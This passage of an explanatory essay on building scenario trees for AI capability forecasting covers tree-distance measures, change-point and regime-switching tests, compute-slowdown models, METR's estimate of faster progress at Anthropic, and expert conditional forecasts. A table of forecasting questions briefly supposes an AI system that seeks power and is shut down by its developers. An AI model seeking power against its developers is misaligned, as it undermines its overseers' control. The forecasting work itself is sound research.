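Here π(*i*, *j*) is the probability moved from path *i* in one tree to path *j* in the other, and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the sum of the gaps between the two paths at all stages. The ordinary transportation distance requires only that the moves add up to the correct path probabilities. The nested distance also requires them to match the conditional probabilities from every pair of nodes onwards, so the moves cannot pair paths using information not yet available at those nodes.

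The calculation starts at the last stage and works backwards. At that stage, the distance between two nodes is the gap between their values. At earlier stages, it is that gap plus the smallest probability-weighted average distance that can be achieved by matching one node's children to the other's.

In the example, the ordinary distance is zero because the paths are identical. The late-information tree has a single one-year node, which leads to 20 or 80 hours with probability one half each. Matching it to the node that leads only to 20 hours means moving half the probability by two doublings, an average of 1 doubling. Matching it to the node that leads only to 80 hours gives the same average, so the nested distance is 1 doubling.

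Kirui and colleagues cite a theorem of Pflug and Pichler that bounds the error in a planner's costs. If costs are convex in the decisions and change by at most *L* for each unit of distance between paths, the best expected costs under two trees differ by at most *L* times their nested distance. The regulator's problem meets neither condition. Its harm jumps from 0 to 30 units at exactly 40 hours, so no finite *L* exists, and the yes-or-no choice of building a scheme breaks convexity. A small nested distance is therefore reassuring when costs rise gradually with capability, but not when they jump at a milestone.

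The distance is still useful for deciding how many branches to use. Kirui and colleagues test their method on a running maximum, which records the highest value so far, as a frontier series does. Over four stages, the distance from the original process is 0.313 for a tree with two branches per node and 0.107 for a tree with three. A modeller can also set an acceptable distance in advance and let the algorithm add branches until the tree meets it.

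### Grouping paths by the best decision

A tree can be close to the model and still merge the wrong futures. *Regret-Based Scenario-Tree Construction for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Deterministic Constraints* shows this with four equally likely prices: −10, −8, −2 and 4. A planner pays for up to 4 units of capacity and later uses it to buy at a negative price or sell at a positive one. With full information about the price, the best plan earns 16 on average.

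If the tree has room for only two groups, the statistically closest choice is {−10, −8} and {−2, 4}. The second group combines a price at which the planner should buy with one at which it should sell, so the average profit falls to 12. Grouping the three negative prices together fits worse statistically but preserves the full profit of 16, because the same action is best throughout each group.

The regret of a node is the expected extra cost of making one decision for all its histories instead of the best decision for each. When uncertainty affects costs but not which actions are possible, the total loss from merging histories is exactly the sum of the nodes' regrets, weighted by node probability. The regret-based method is designed to build a tree that minimises this sum.

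The capability tree in the table has the same problem. Suppose the regulator's costs stay the same, but the harm now occurs if the horizon is at least 160 hours after two years. Building the late scheme is worthwhile if the chance of that harm is above 14/30, or 47 percent. Under the model, the chance passes this level almost exactly at the median first-year growth, in the middle of the middle group. With three groups, the expected cost of waiting is 10.8 units, so the regulator acts now at a cost of 10. With two groups, split at the median, waiting costs 9.8, the same to one decimal place as with full knowledge of the first-year horizon. The extra branch makes the decision worse because the middle group combines paths that call for different actions.

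A single choice like this is easy to calculate directly. For longer problems, the regret-based method first uses reinforcement learning on simulated episodes to estimate the cost of each decision. This takes about two hours for 100,000 episodes. The method then builds the tree forward, repeatedly adding a branch below the node with the most regret.

The experiments covered energy storage, with synthetic and historical Belgian electricity prices, and a production problem with four components. Each episode had 40 stages, and the trees were normally built from 30,000 simulated paths. With synthetic prices and in the production problem, regret-based trees produced higher average rewards than trees built by random sampling or by minimising statistical distance, at every tree size tested. With historical prices, some versions of the regret-based method again produced the highest average rewards,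 but others did not. In the production problem, the distance-based trees did worse than the randomly sampled ones.

These results support the method for its intended use, problems that a planner solves repeatedly. A regulator who reviews AI once a year would have less use for the learned estimates, but could still place the boundaries between branches where the best decision changes.

### Trees of technological progress

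The worked example closest to a capability tree comes from clean-energy planning. *A Dynamic Strategic Plan for Transition to Campus-Scale Clean Electricity* (Şener, Kocuk and Yüksel, 2025) plans purchases of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries for Middle East Technical University in Ankara over 15 years. The costs and efficiency of future equipment are uncertain, so the best time to buy depends on how fast the technology improves.

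For solar power, they calculate how much cost and efficiency changed over five-year periods in the past, take logarithms, and cluster the results into two rates of progress:

| Solar progress over five years | Probability | Installation cost multiplied by | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 7/13 | 0.84 | About 7% |
| Faster | 6/13 | 0.58 | About 10% |

The cost would fall to 70 percent of its starting level after two slow periods and to 34 percent after two fast ones. Clustering cost and efficiency together preserves the link between them. For wind turbines, the researchers found no trend in efficiency and used a single exponential curve for cost, so the tree includes no uncertainty about wind technology.

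The solar probabilities are based on only 13 data points, compared with four steps in the five-model AI example. The difference is smaller than these counts suggest if the points are five-year changes calculated from consecutive years, because neighbouring points then share four of their five years and the series contains only about three separate five-year periods. The solar record still covers a much longer time than the AI example's 2.7 years, and its scales keep their meaning over that time. But 7/13 and 6/13 are rough estimates, since each would have a standard error of 14 percentage points even if the 13 points were fully independent, and overlap makes the error larger.

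The follow-up study by Şener, Kocuk and Yüksel (2026), *Benders Decomposition with Partial Non-Anticipativity Relaxation*, tests investment plans in new simulations with a wider range of operating conditions, such as energy demand. These simulations check whether a plan can keep the campus supplied, but not whether the two rates of solar progress are right.

### What more paths cannot add

Simulating more paths calculates the model's consequences more precisely, but it adds no evidence about AI beyond the five points used to fit the model. With 10,000 paths, the simulated 35 percent chance of reaching 40 hours after one year has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

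The uncertainty from the data is far larger than the simulation error. In the five-model example, changing one model's horizon within METR's interval lowered the volatility from 1.09 to 0.19. Simulating another 10,000 paths with that lower volatility would give about a 1 percent chance of reaching 40 hours, with an even smaller simulation error.

Generating extra paths from a small sample has the same limit. Kirui and colleagues generated new paths from 100 simulated ones and built a tree at a distance of 0.114 from the new paths, almost as good as the 0.107 they achieved with fresh paths from the original process. But the 0.114 does not show how well the original 100 paths represented that process.

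Drawing a different drift for each path, as in the capability example, carries some of this uncertainty into the tree. A modeller could also vary the volatility between paths, or simulate some paths from a straight line and others from a random walk. The modeller would still have to weight these options by judgment, and simulating more paths would not make the weights more accurate.

### Stability and bias

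Kaut and Wallace propose three tests of whether a tree-building method is good enough for a particular decision. The regulator's problem with the 160-hour threshold shows how each test would work on a capability tree.

In-sample stability means that repeated runs of the method give nearly the same best expected cost. The modeller simulates, say, 20 fresh batches of 10,000 paths, builds a tree from each and solves the regulator's problem on every tree. If the costs differ widely, the result depends on which paths happened to be drawn. Some methods, including many versions of moment matching, produce the same tree every time, so the modeller has to vary the number of branches instead. The moment-matching tree for the 40-hour milestone would do badly on this test, because adding a fourth branch raised its crossing probability from 17 to 50 percent.

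To test out-of-sample stability, the modeller calculates the average cost of each tree's recommended decisions on one much larger set of new paths from the same model. The costs should again be nearly equal across the 20 trees. Decisions after the first year need an extra rule, because a new path will rarely pass exactly through a node. The modeller can use the decision at the nearest node, or build a new tree each year from the horizon reached so far. Pavirani and colleagues rebuild their trees at every time step.

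Bias is the gap between the cost of the tree's decision and the lowest cost possible under the full model. For large problems that lowest cost is usually unknown, so analysts must approximate it with a much bigger tree. In the regulator's problem, the lowest cost can be calculated directly and is 9.8 units.

The three-branch tree passes both stability tests but fails the test for bias. With batches of 10,000 paths, acting now would look best on practically every tree, at a cost of 10, and it also costs 10 on any set of new paths. The results agree almost perfectly, but waiting would cost about 0.15 units less. If acting now cost 10.7, it would still look best on the tree, and waiting would cost nearly 0.9 units less.

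All three tests assume the model is correct. Pavirani and colleagues draw their scenarios from the same process that generates their test data, so that forecast errors cannot affect the comparison between planning methods. With historical data, such errors can affect the results. In the regret-based experiments with Belgian prices, one version of the method predicted lower costs than the distance-based trees but did not reliably earn higher rewards. This may be because the price model missed changes in how prices behaved, even though it was fitted to the same years used for the test.

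A capability tree could have the same weakness even if it passed every test. With enough well-placed branches, a tree built from the random walk and one built from the straight line would both be stable and nearly unbiased, even though the two models give different chances of reaching 40 hours.

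## Branch points that the record does not show

A tree made from simulated paths can contain only events that the simulation can produce. If every path follows the same random walk, no path includes a shortage of computing power, an agreed pause or a lasting change in the pace of progress. A modeller who wants such branches has to add them, and most of the evidence for their probabilities comes from outside the benchmark record.

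### One history

The record shows only the path that AI development took. Progress might have stalled in 2023, or reasoning models might have arrived a year earlier, but nobody observed those branches or how likely they were.

Financial markets have only one history too, so analysts cut it into short pieces and treat each as a separate draw. Mitra's study of the FTSE-100, an index of large British companies, does this with 274 monthly returns from 1984 to 2007. This assumes stationarity, meaning that the process generating the returns keeps the same probabilities throughout. If distant months are also nearly independent, averages over one long history approach averages over all the histories that could have happened, a property called ergodicity. A crash in one decade is then evidence about the chance of a crash in another.

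This assumption is much weaker for AI. There have been few steps, and what caused one may never recur. Reasoning models, for example, could only be introduced once. AI systems also now take part in AI research, so the size of the next step may depend on the capability level already reached.

If the pace of AI progress has changed once in the seven years since 2019, and such changes arrive at random at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from one change every 15 months to one every 277 years. A tree needs a much narrower range to put a probability on a change next year.

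### Regimes, outside events and choices

Branch points differ in how planners learn about them and in where their probabilities come from.

A hidden regime change alters the drift or volatility. Forecasters can only infer it from later scores, and they may never be certain that it happened.

An outside event, such as a shortage of computing power, is usually visible soon after it begins. Forecasters can find evidence about its probability in data on chip production or company budgets, which go back further than AI benchmarks do.

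A choice, such as a pause in training, is harder to handle. If the regulator using the tree makes the choice, it doesn't need a probability at all. It needs a decision node, where it compares the branches and picks one. If other people make the choice, their decision may still depend on what the regulator does. Planners call this decision-dependent uncertainty. The ordinary problem is to choose the action *x* that minimises

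Σ*_s* *p*(*s*) × cost(*x*, *s*)

over the scenarios *s*. With decision-dependent uncertainty, *p*(*s*) becomes *p*(*s* | *x*), so each action has its own set of probabilities.

In an invented case, the chance of crossing a milestone is 10 percent if companies pause and 50 percent if they don't. The chance that companies pause is 50 percent if the regulator starts a licensing scheme and 10 percent if it does nothing. As before, crossing without a scheme causes 30 units of harm.

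A regulator that does nothing faces a 46 percent chance of crossing and an expected cost of 13.8 units. A tree that fixes the chance of a pause at 25 percent puts these figures at 40 percent and 12 units, so a scheme priced at 13 would look too expensive even though it is worth buying. The 25 percent is correct only if the regulator has a 37.5 percent chance of starting the scheme, but whether to start it is the decision the tree is supposed to inform.

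A pause is a real possibility. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. Forecasts can also influence such choices. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown but also argues for one. If that argument leads to a slowdown, the assumption will no longer hold and events will not test the forecast.

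### Testing for a change of trend

Statisticians look for a hidden change of regime with a change-point test. The simplest version fits two joined straight lines:

*y*(*t*) = *a* + μ₁*t* + (μ₂ − μ₁) × max(0, *t* − τ) + *e*(*t*)

Here τ is the break date, μ₁ is the drift before it and μ₂ the drift after it. The analyst tries each possible date and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. A common test then compares that sum, *S*₁, with the sum for a single straight line, *S*₀:

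*F* = [(*S*₀ − *S*₁)/*q*] / [*S*₁/(*n* − *k*)]

*n* is the number of observations, *k* is the number of parameters in the model with a break, and *q* is the number of those parameters that the break adds.

Searching for the best break date makes false alarms more likely, because chance alone will produce a fairly convincing break somewhere. In a test for one change in average growth in a long series, the usual 5 percent threshold for *F* is 3.8 if the analyst fixed the date in advance, but nearly 9 if the analyst searched the middle 70 percent of the series.

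How much data a test needs depends mainly on volatility. METR's shortest and longest windows gave doubling times of 88.6 and 196.5 days, or 4.12 and 1.86 doublings a year. If horizons follow a random walk with a volatility of 1.09, as in the five-model example, a test needs about 3.6 years of data on each side of a known break to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change between those two rates. If the volatility is 0.19, which is also consistent with the data on those five models, it needs about six weeks on each side, ignoring measurement error. Measuring more models within the same period would help establish the volatility but would hardly improve the estimates of drift.

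### The break in 2024

Ho and colleagues applied a test of this kind to their combined capability scale, on which the ECI is based. The test identified a break in April 2024, when frontier growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is an increase by a factor of 1.95, just below the twofold threshold they had set for declaring an acceleration. They note that METR's original paper found a possible acceleration in time horizons in the same year.

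The two findings are not independent, since many of the same models contribute to both. The date of the break is also imprecise. One estimate of the uncertainty in METR's series, from a discussion of the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, has a 5th percentile at the start of 2023, a median in late April 2024 and a 95th percentile in mid-May 2024.

If the break came in April 2024, some models without step-by-step reasoning were already on the faster trend, because OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September. That would weaken the case for reasoning models, the obvious candidate, as the cause. A modeller who attributes the faster trend to reasoning models will expect it to end when that method stops producing gains, but a trend with a different cause could last longer or end sooner.

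The faster progress may also not extend to all capabilities. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, but that benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would have been hard to detect.

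### How reliable the alarms are

Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with a known answer. In a typical setup, they generated 30 benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty and 600 models over ten years, with capabilities that rise steadily until the start of 2027 and faster after that. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores below 5 percent or above 95 percent. They estimated capabilities from the remaining scores, fitted two joined lines to the frontier models, and reported an acceleration if the second slope was large enough compared with the first.

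With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The share of models that accelerated mattered less, and detection was 27 percent faster if every model sped up than if only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold acceleration was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold one.

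The method's weakness is that it often raises false alarms. In artificial data with no acceleration, it did so 38 percent of the time on average, with rates from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the observation period. Suppose a planner believes there is a 20 percent chance that progress has recently sped up, and that the method never misses a real acceleration. An alarm raises that chance to only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40 percent. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

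Real data are probably harder to interpret than the artificial scores in these tests, which scatter around a fixed trend. Real scores may behave more like a random walk, in which a run of lucky steps can look like a new regime for years.

Another check is to run the test on dates when nothing notable happened. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026) did this with monthly counts of US patents on AI and an index of Google searches about it. For each month of 2022, it took the 12 months before and the 12 months after and measured how much better two separate models fitted them than one did. Four of the months contained milestones, including the releases of Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT, and the other eight served as placebos.

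The strongest break came in February, a placebo month, and ChatGPT's month ranked 11th of 12. This is only weak evidence that ChatGPT changed nothing. One of the eight placebo months would rank first two times in three by chance alone, and patent applications usually stay unpublished for 18 months, so any effect had little time to appear in the patent counts. The result shows how easily an analyst who tested only the milestone months could have found a break at one of them. A similar comparison for April 2024 would show whether that break stands out from those at other dates in the benchmark record.

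Recent breaks are even harder to judge. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, well above the company's earlier trend on its own version of the ECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's growth rates for two possible break dates:

| Break at the release of | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
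| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The apparent acceleration more than doubles if the break is moved by one model, because only two months separate Claude Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd examined other indicators, including revenue and the price of computing power. He concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

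### Regimes that can switch back

A change-point test describes a break that has already happened. A Markov-switching model also gives the probability of future changes. In each period, the series is in one of several regimes, and growth depends on the regime *s*:

*y*(*t* + 1) − *y*(*t*) = μ*_s* + σ*_s* × *z*

The probability of moving from regime *i* to regime *j* in the next period is *a*(*i*, *j*), and it depends only on the current regime. Nobody observes the regimes directly. The forecaster keeps a probability for each one and updates it after every period, in two steps:

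1. Allow for a possible switch: *p*′(*j*) = Σ*_i* *p*(*i*) × *a*(*i*, *j*).
2. Multiply each *p*′(*j*) by the likelihood of the observed growth under regime *j*, then rescale the results so that they sum to one.

A regime-switching model seems well suited to scenario trees because its switching probabilities could become branch probabilities, but they are difficult to estimate. Two regimes require six parameters (two drifts, two volatilities and two switching probabilities), while METR's 11 record-setting models provide only ten increments.

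Mitra's FTSE-100 model is fitted to a more suitable record. The model has three regimes, which Mitra interprets as growth, recession and transition. The growth regime has a 71 percent chance of continuing each month, so it lasts an average of 1/(1 − 0.71), or 3.4 months. The fitted probabilities imply more than 100 switches between regimes over the 274 months, which is enough to estimate how often each kind of switch occurs.

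Even that record has little data on rare events. Mitra's growth regime includes a separate distribution with an average return of −30.17 percent and a weight below 1 percent. This distribution represents about one month, the crash of October 1987.

The AI record contains perhaps one switch, from slow to fast. The best-fitting estimate of the probability of ever switching back is zero, because it hasn't happened yet. A planner can replace that zero with a judgment, but the tree's slow branch then comes from the judgment, not the data. Mitra's model also assumes constant switching probabilities, so it still relies on stationarity.

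### What half a year of results reveals

Suppose a modeller chooses two regimes anyway. In this invented example, horizons double every 88.6 days in the fast regime and every 196.5 days in the slow one. Volatility is 1.09 in both, the two regimes are equally likely at the start, and the regime doesn't change during the year.

Over half a year, the expected gain is 2.06 doublings in the fast regime and 0.93 in the slow one. The standard deviation is 1.09 × √0.5, or 0.77 doublings, so the two ranges overlap heavily. If the horizon rises by 2.0 doublings, the normal density at that value is 2.6 times as high in the fast regime as in the slow one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the fast regime then rises from 50 percent to 2.6/(2.6 + 1), or about 72 percent.

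| Gain in half a year (doublings) | Horizon, starting from 320 minutes | Probability of the fast regime |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 hours | 13% |
| 1.0 | 11 hours | 28% |
| 1.5 | 15 hours | 50% |
| 2.0 | 21 hours | 72% |
| 2.5 | 30 hours | 87% |
| 3.0 | 43 hours | 95% |

A gain almost exactly equal to the fast regime's average still leaves a 28 percent chance that the regime is slow. With measurement errors as large as those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, the same gain would raise the probability of the fast regime to only 65 percent.

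A tree that splits into a fast branch and a slow branch after half a year therefore assumes that planners will know which branch they are on, when they won't. The regulator's problem shows why this matters. Suppose harm occurs if the horizon reaches 80 hours by the end of the year, and the regulator holds a review after six months, when the horizon has risen by 2.0 doublings to 21 hours. The chance of reaching 80 hours is 58 percent in the fast regime and 10 percent in the slow one. As before, the late scheme is worthwhile only if that chance is above 47 percent.

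In the tree that reveals the regime, the regulator builds the scheme in the fast branch and holds off in the slow one, at an average cost of 11.0 units. The real regulator knows only that the fast regime has a probability of 72 percent. It therefore faces a 45 percent chance of harm and holds off, at an expected cost of 13.4 units.

The remedy is to simulate paths with hidden regimes but group them only by what a planner could observe, such as the horizon at each review. Each node then contains a mix of fast and slow paths, in the proportions that the evidence supports. In this example, the probability of the fast regime typically takes about 16 months of fast growth to reach 95 percent. If the volatility were 0.19, it would take about two weeks, ignoring measurement error. The volatility estimate therefore also determines how late the tree should separate the regimes.

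The calculation leaves out the possibility of a single jump. Among the 29 properties of electronic components that M'Hamdi and Jeong examined in detail, 78 percent of episodes of substantial advance lasted only one year. If AI progressed in the same way, a fast half-year would be poor evidence that the next would be fast too. To allow for this, the scenario tree needs at least one more branch.

### A slowdown in computing power

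If the series can't supply a branch, a causal model may. Such a model describes what drives progress, and the modeller then changes one of the drivers. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this for compute in November 2025. They start from two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the compute used to train a model, *E* is the compute used for experiments, and *A* measures how efficiently algorithms use training compute. In the first equation, better algorithms are equivalent to more compute. In the second, λ is how strongly experiments affect algorithms, and β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

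If experimental compute grows at a constant rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experimental compute grow in step, which gives

growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

where ε is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1 percent more training compute. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means that ε is constant too. Halving the growth of compute would therefore halve the growth of horizons. In the five-model example, the drift would fall from 2.41 to 1.2 doublings a year, and going from 320 minutes to a working month of 167 hours would take about 4.1 years instead of 2.1.

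Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε is constant within two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods but differ in compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its compute. The relationship flattened somewhat at the top, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

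If compute spending follows OpenAI's own projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI reaches one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years, because AI can complete only shorter tasks at that level and more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period. Diminishing returns to compute lengthen the delays. At the estimated rate, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

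The dates already look too late. The best models had reached tasks of about a working week by November 2026, so one-month tasks are about seven months away at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported. The rule linking the two growth rates is more useful for a tree than the dates, because a modeller can apply it to a newer starting point.

That rule is limited because the model treats compute as the only input to algorithmic research, so AI systems cannot speed up progress by doing researchers' work. If human researchers are added as an input, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent without them. But a rapid increase in the amount of research done by AI could break the link between compute and progress. The model also includes no probability that compute growth will slow, so it can be used to estimate the effect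 of that branch but not its likelihood.

### Faster research at Anthropic

By contrast, if AI speeds up AI research, progress can accelerate without faster growth in compute. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside attempt to measure this.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models, according to Infobae. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that they held about fifteen interviews and that METR took no payment. The staff compared the growth of Anthropic's benchmark index before and after October 2025, then used the interviews and internal data to judge what had caused the change.

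METR concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The index's 95 percent interval is narrower, at 1.5 to 2.8, and does not account for every choice in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

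If a threshold is two years away at the old pace, it is 22 months away at 1.1 times that pace, 17 months at 1.4 times, just under 13 months at 1.9 times and about eight months at 2.9 times. A tree with a single accelerated branch would hide most of that spread.

The cause of the acceleration affects what happens next. METR is confident that it was not faster growth in training compute, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which matches the AI-driven speed-up Lifland and colleagues infer from the report. If METR is right, the compute model's central assumption may already be failing at Anthropic. A modeller should then be cautious about using the compute model for a slow branch and METR's result for a fast one, as if the two could be added together.

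METR says its estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees with many of the conclusions but says it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

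Whether the acceleration will last is even less certain. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Forecasters therefore still have to use judgment to estimate the probabilities of a lasting speed-up, a further acceleration and a return to the old pace.

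Forecasters had earlier considered the faster branch unlikely. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Less than three months before METR's report, the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' own models estimated a probability of less than 4 percent for an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November.

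## Scenario sets and conditional trees made for AI

Past benchmark results provide few branch probabilities, so anyone building AI scenarios must get them elsewhere or leave them out. One research group asked forecasters for conditional probabilities. Several public bodies and think tanks have published scenarios without probabilities, and another group simulates a causal model whose inputs combine measurements and judgment.

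### Asking experts where to branch

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, has produced the closest thing to a published probability tree for AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) started from a distant outcome, human extinction caused by AI before 2100, and asked which earlier events would change its probability. They defined extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000.

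The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. In interviews of about an hour, each participant gave a probability of extinction, then named an event that was at least 10 percent likely and would raise that probability a lot. The participant then assumed this event had happened and named a later one, and usually a third. The researchers turned the answers into 75 yes-or-no questions with rules for settling them.

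After a quick screening round, 13 of the questions were studied more closely. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened, although each expert answered only a few of the questions, chosen at random. On average, the experts put the chance of extinction at 16.8 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25 percent.

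### Measuring how informative a question is

McCaslin and colleagues rank questions by their value of information, the amount that the answer would be expected to change a person's forecast. If *c* is the event in the question and *U* is the final outcome,

VOI = *P*(*c*) × KL(*P*(*U* | *c*), *P*(*U*)) + *P*(not *c*) × KL(*P*(*U* | not *c*), *P*(*U*))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a yes-or-no outcome it is

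KL(*q*, *p*) = *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and rises as they move apart. The highest possible VOI is the entropy of *U*, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is the VOI of learning the outcome itself. Dividing a question's VOI by this entropy gives the share of the uncertainty that the question is expected to resolve.

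One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent, but would raise it to 10 percent if a particular event happened. The superforecaster gave that event a probability of only 0.5 percent. Under the formula, the question of whether it will happen scores 25 percent of the maximum. By comparison, a hypothetical event with a 50 percent probability that would raise the same forecast from 0.1 to 0.15 percent scores 1.7 percent of the maximum.

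Probable events can't score highly for a sceptic, because *P*(*U* | *c*) cannot exceed *P*(*U*)/*P*(*c*). Someone who gives *U* a 0.1 percent chance and *c* a 50 percent chance can raise their estimate of *U* to at most 0.2 percent if *c* happens.

The same measure works for any branch point. In the regulator's invented tree, where the first year is either fast or slow, learning which it was resolves 19 percent of the uncertainty about whether the milestone falls in the second year. But the measure does not reflect whether the information would change a decision. If building the licensing scheme early cost 8 units instead of 10, the regulator would build it at once, and an equally informative review would come too late to affect the choice.

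### What each camp would watch

The table gives the two highest-ranked questions for each camp and period, with the average share of uncertainty they resolve.

| Period | Sceptical superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money (3.6%) | The same question (1.3%) |
| By 2030 | Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (1.7%) | AI buys more than $1 million of goods or services a year on its own (1.0%) |
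| 2050–2070 | AI unintentionally kills more than a million people and the response does little to reduce the risk (6.3%) | No AI system is both generally capable and aligned with its developers' aims (14.7%) |
| 2050–2070 | Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power (1.6%) | Investment in AI is high and indicators of safety are poor (10.2%) |

The superforecasters tended to give more weight to concrete harms, and the experts to whether alignment had succeeded. If no capable, aligned system existed in 2070, the experts would raise their estimate of the risk by half on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth, perhaps because they would take it as a sign that nobody had built such capable AI.

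These rankings are fragile. The superforecaster with the 25 percent score accounts for most of the 3.6 percent average in the first row, and the other seven average about 0.5 percent. None of the differences between questions was statistically significant. The researchers had picked the question about AI purchases at random from the half that did worst in screening, yet the experts ranked it second for 2030. (They never rated the question about a million deaths.)

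McCaslin and colleagues also compared their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (*p* = 0.025). The comparison somewhat favoured their questions, because the superforecasters who rated both sets had also helped screen the interview questions for informativeness.

Turning a ranked list of questions into a tree requires probabilities for combinations of events. Seven superforecasters supplied these for the 16 possible combinations of outcomes on four of their top questions. By then, their average estimate of the chance of extinction had risen to 0.94 percent, partly because two of them had raised their estimates about fourfold. That average would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did.

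Most of the questions have clear tests. The one about voting and money, for example, can resolve yes if AI systems keep at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Others rely on opinion, such as one that depends on whether the researcher Joe Carlsmith says he is at least 90 percent confident that AI meeting his own definition exists. The probabilities are all personal judgments, and none are calculated from a benchmark series.

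### Sets of futures without probabilities

Government planners have mostly chosen a different format. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describe four classes of future:

- Progress stalls: AI can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but remains unreliable and needs substantial help.
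- Progress slows: AI handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, and people review important decisions.
- Progress continues: AI does many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates: AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own.

Each class also has scores from 1 to 5 on nine capabilities, from language to robotics, and two variants with a different mix of strengths. In one variant of continued progress, for example, AI stays entirely digital. The team used interviews, published research and trend extrapolations, with evidence up to October 2025. AI may advance quickly in software and slowly in the physical world, which this format can show but a tree for a single scale would miss.

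The classes describe where AI could be in 2030 but not when their paths would separate, so they resemble the endpoints of a scenario fan. Their boundaries also overlap, so a system that can reliably do ten-hour tasks could belong to the first class or the second. Hobbs and colleagues do not assign probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict its pace. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four classes.

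The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research on AI capabilities and risks, also uses the four classes to describe the range of possible capabilities in 2030. Hobbs and colleagues thank members of the report's writing team for their input, so its use of the classes is not independent support for them.

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. They differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many lead it. Each scenario has two endings.

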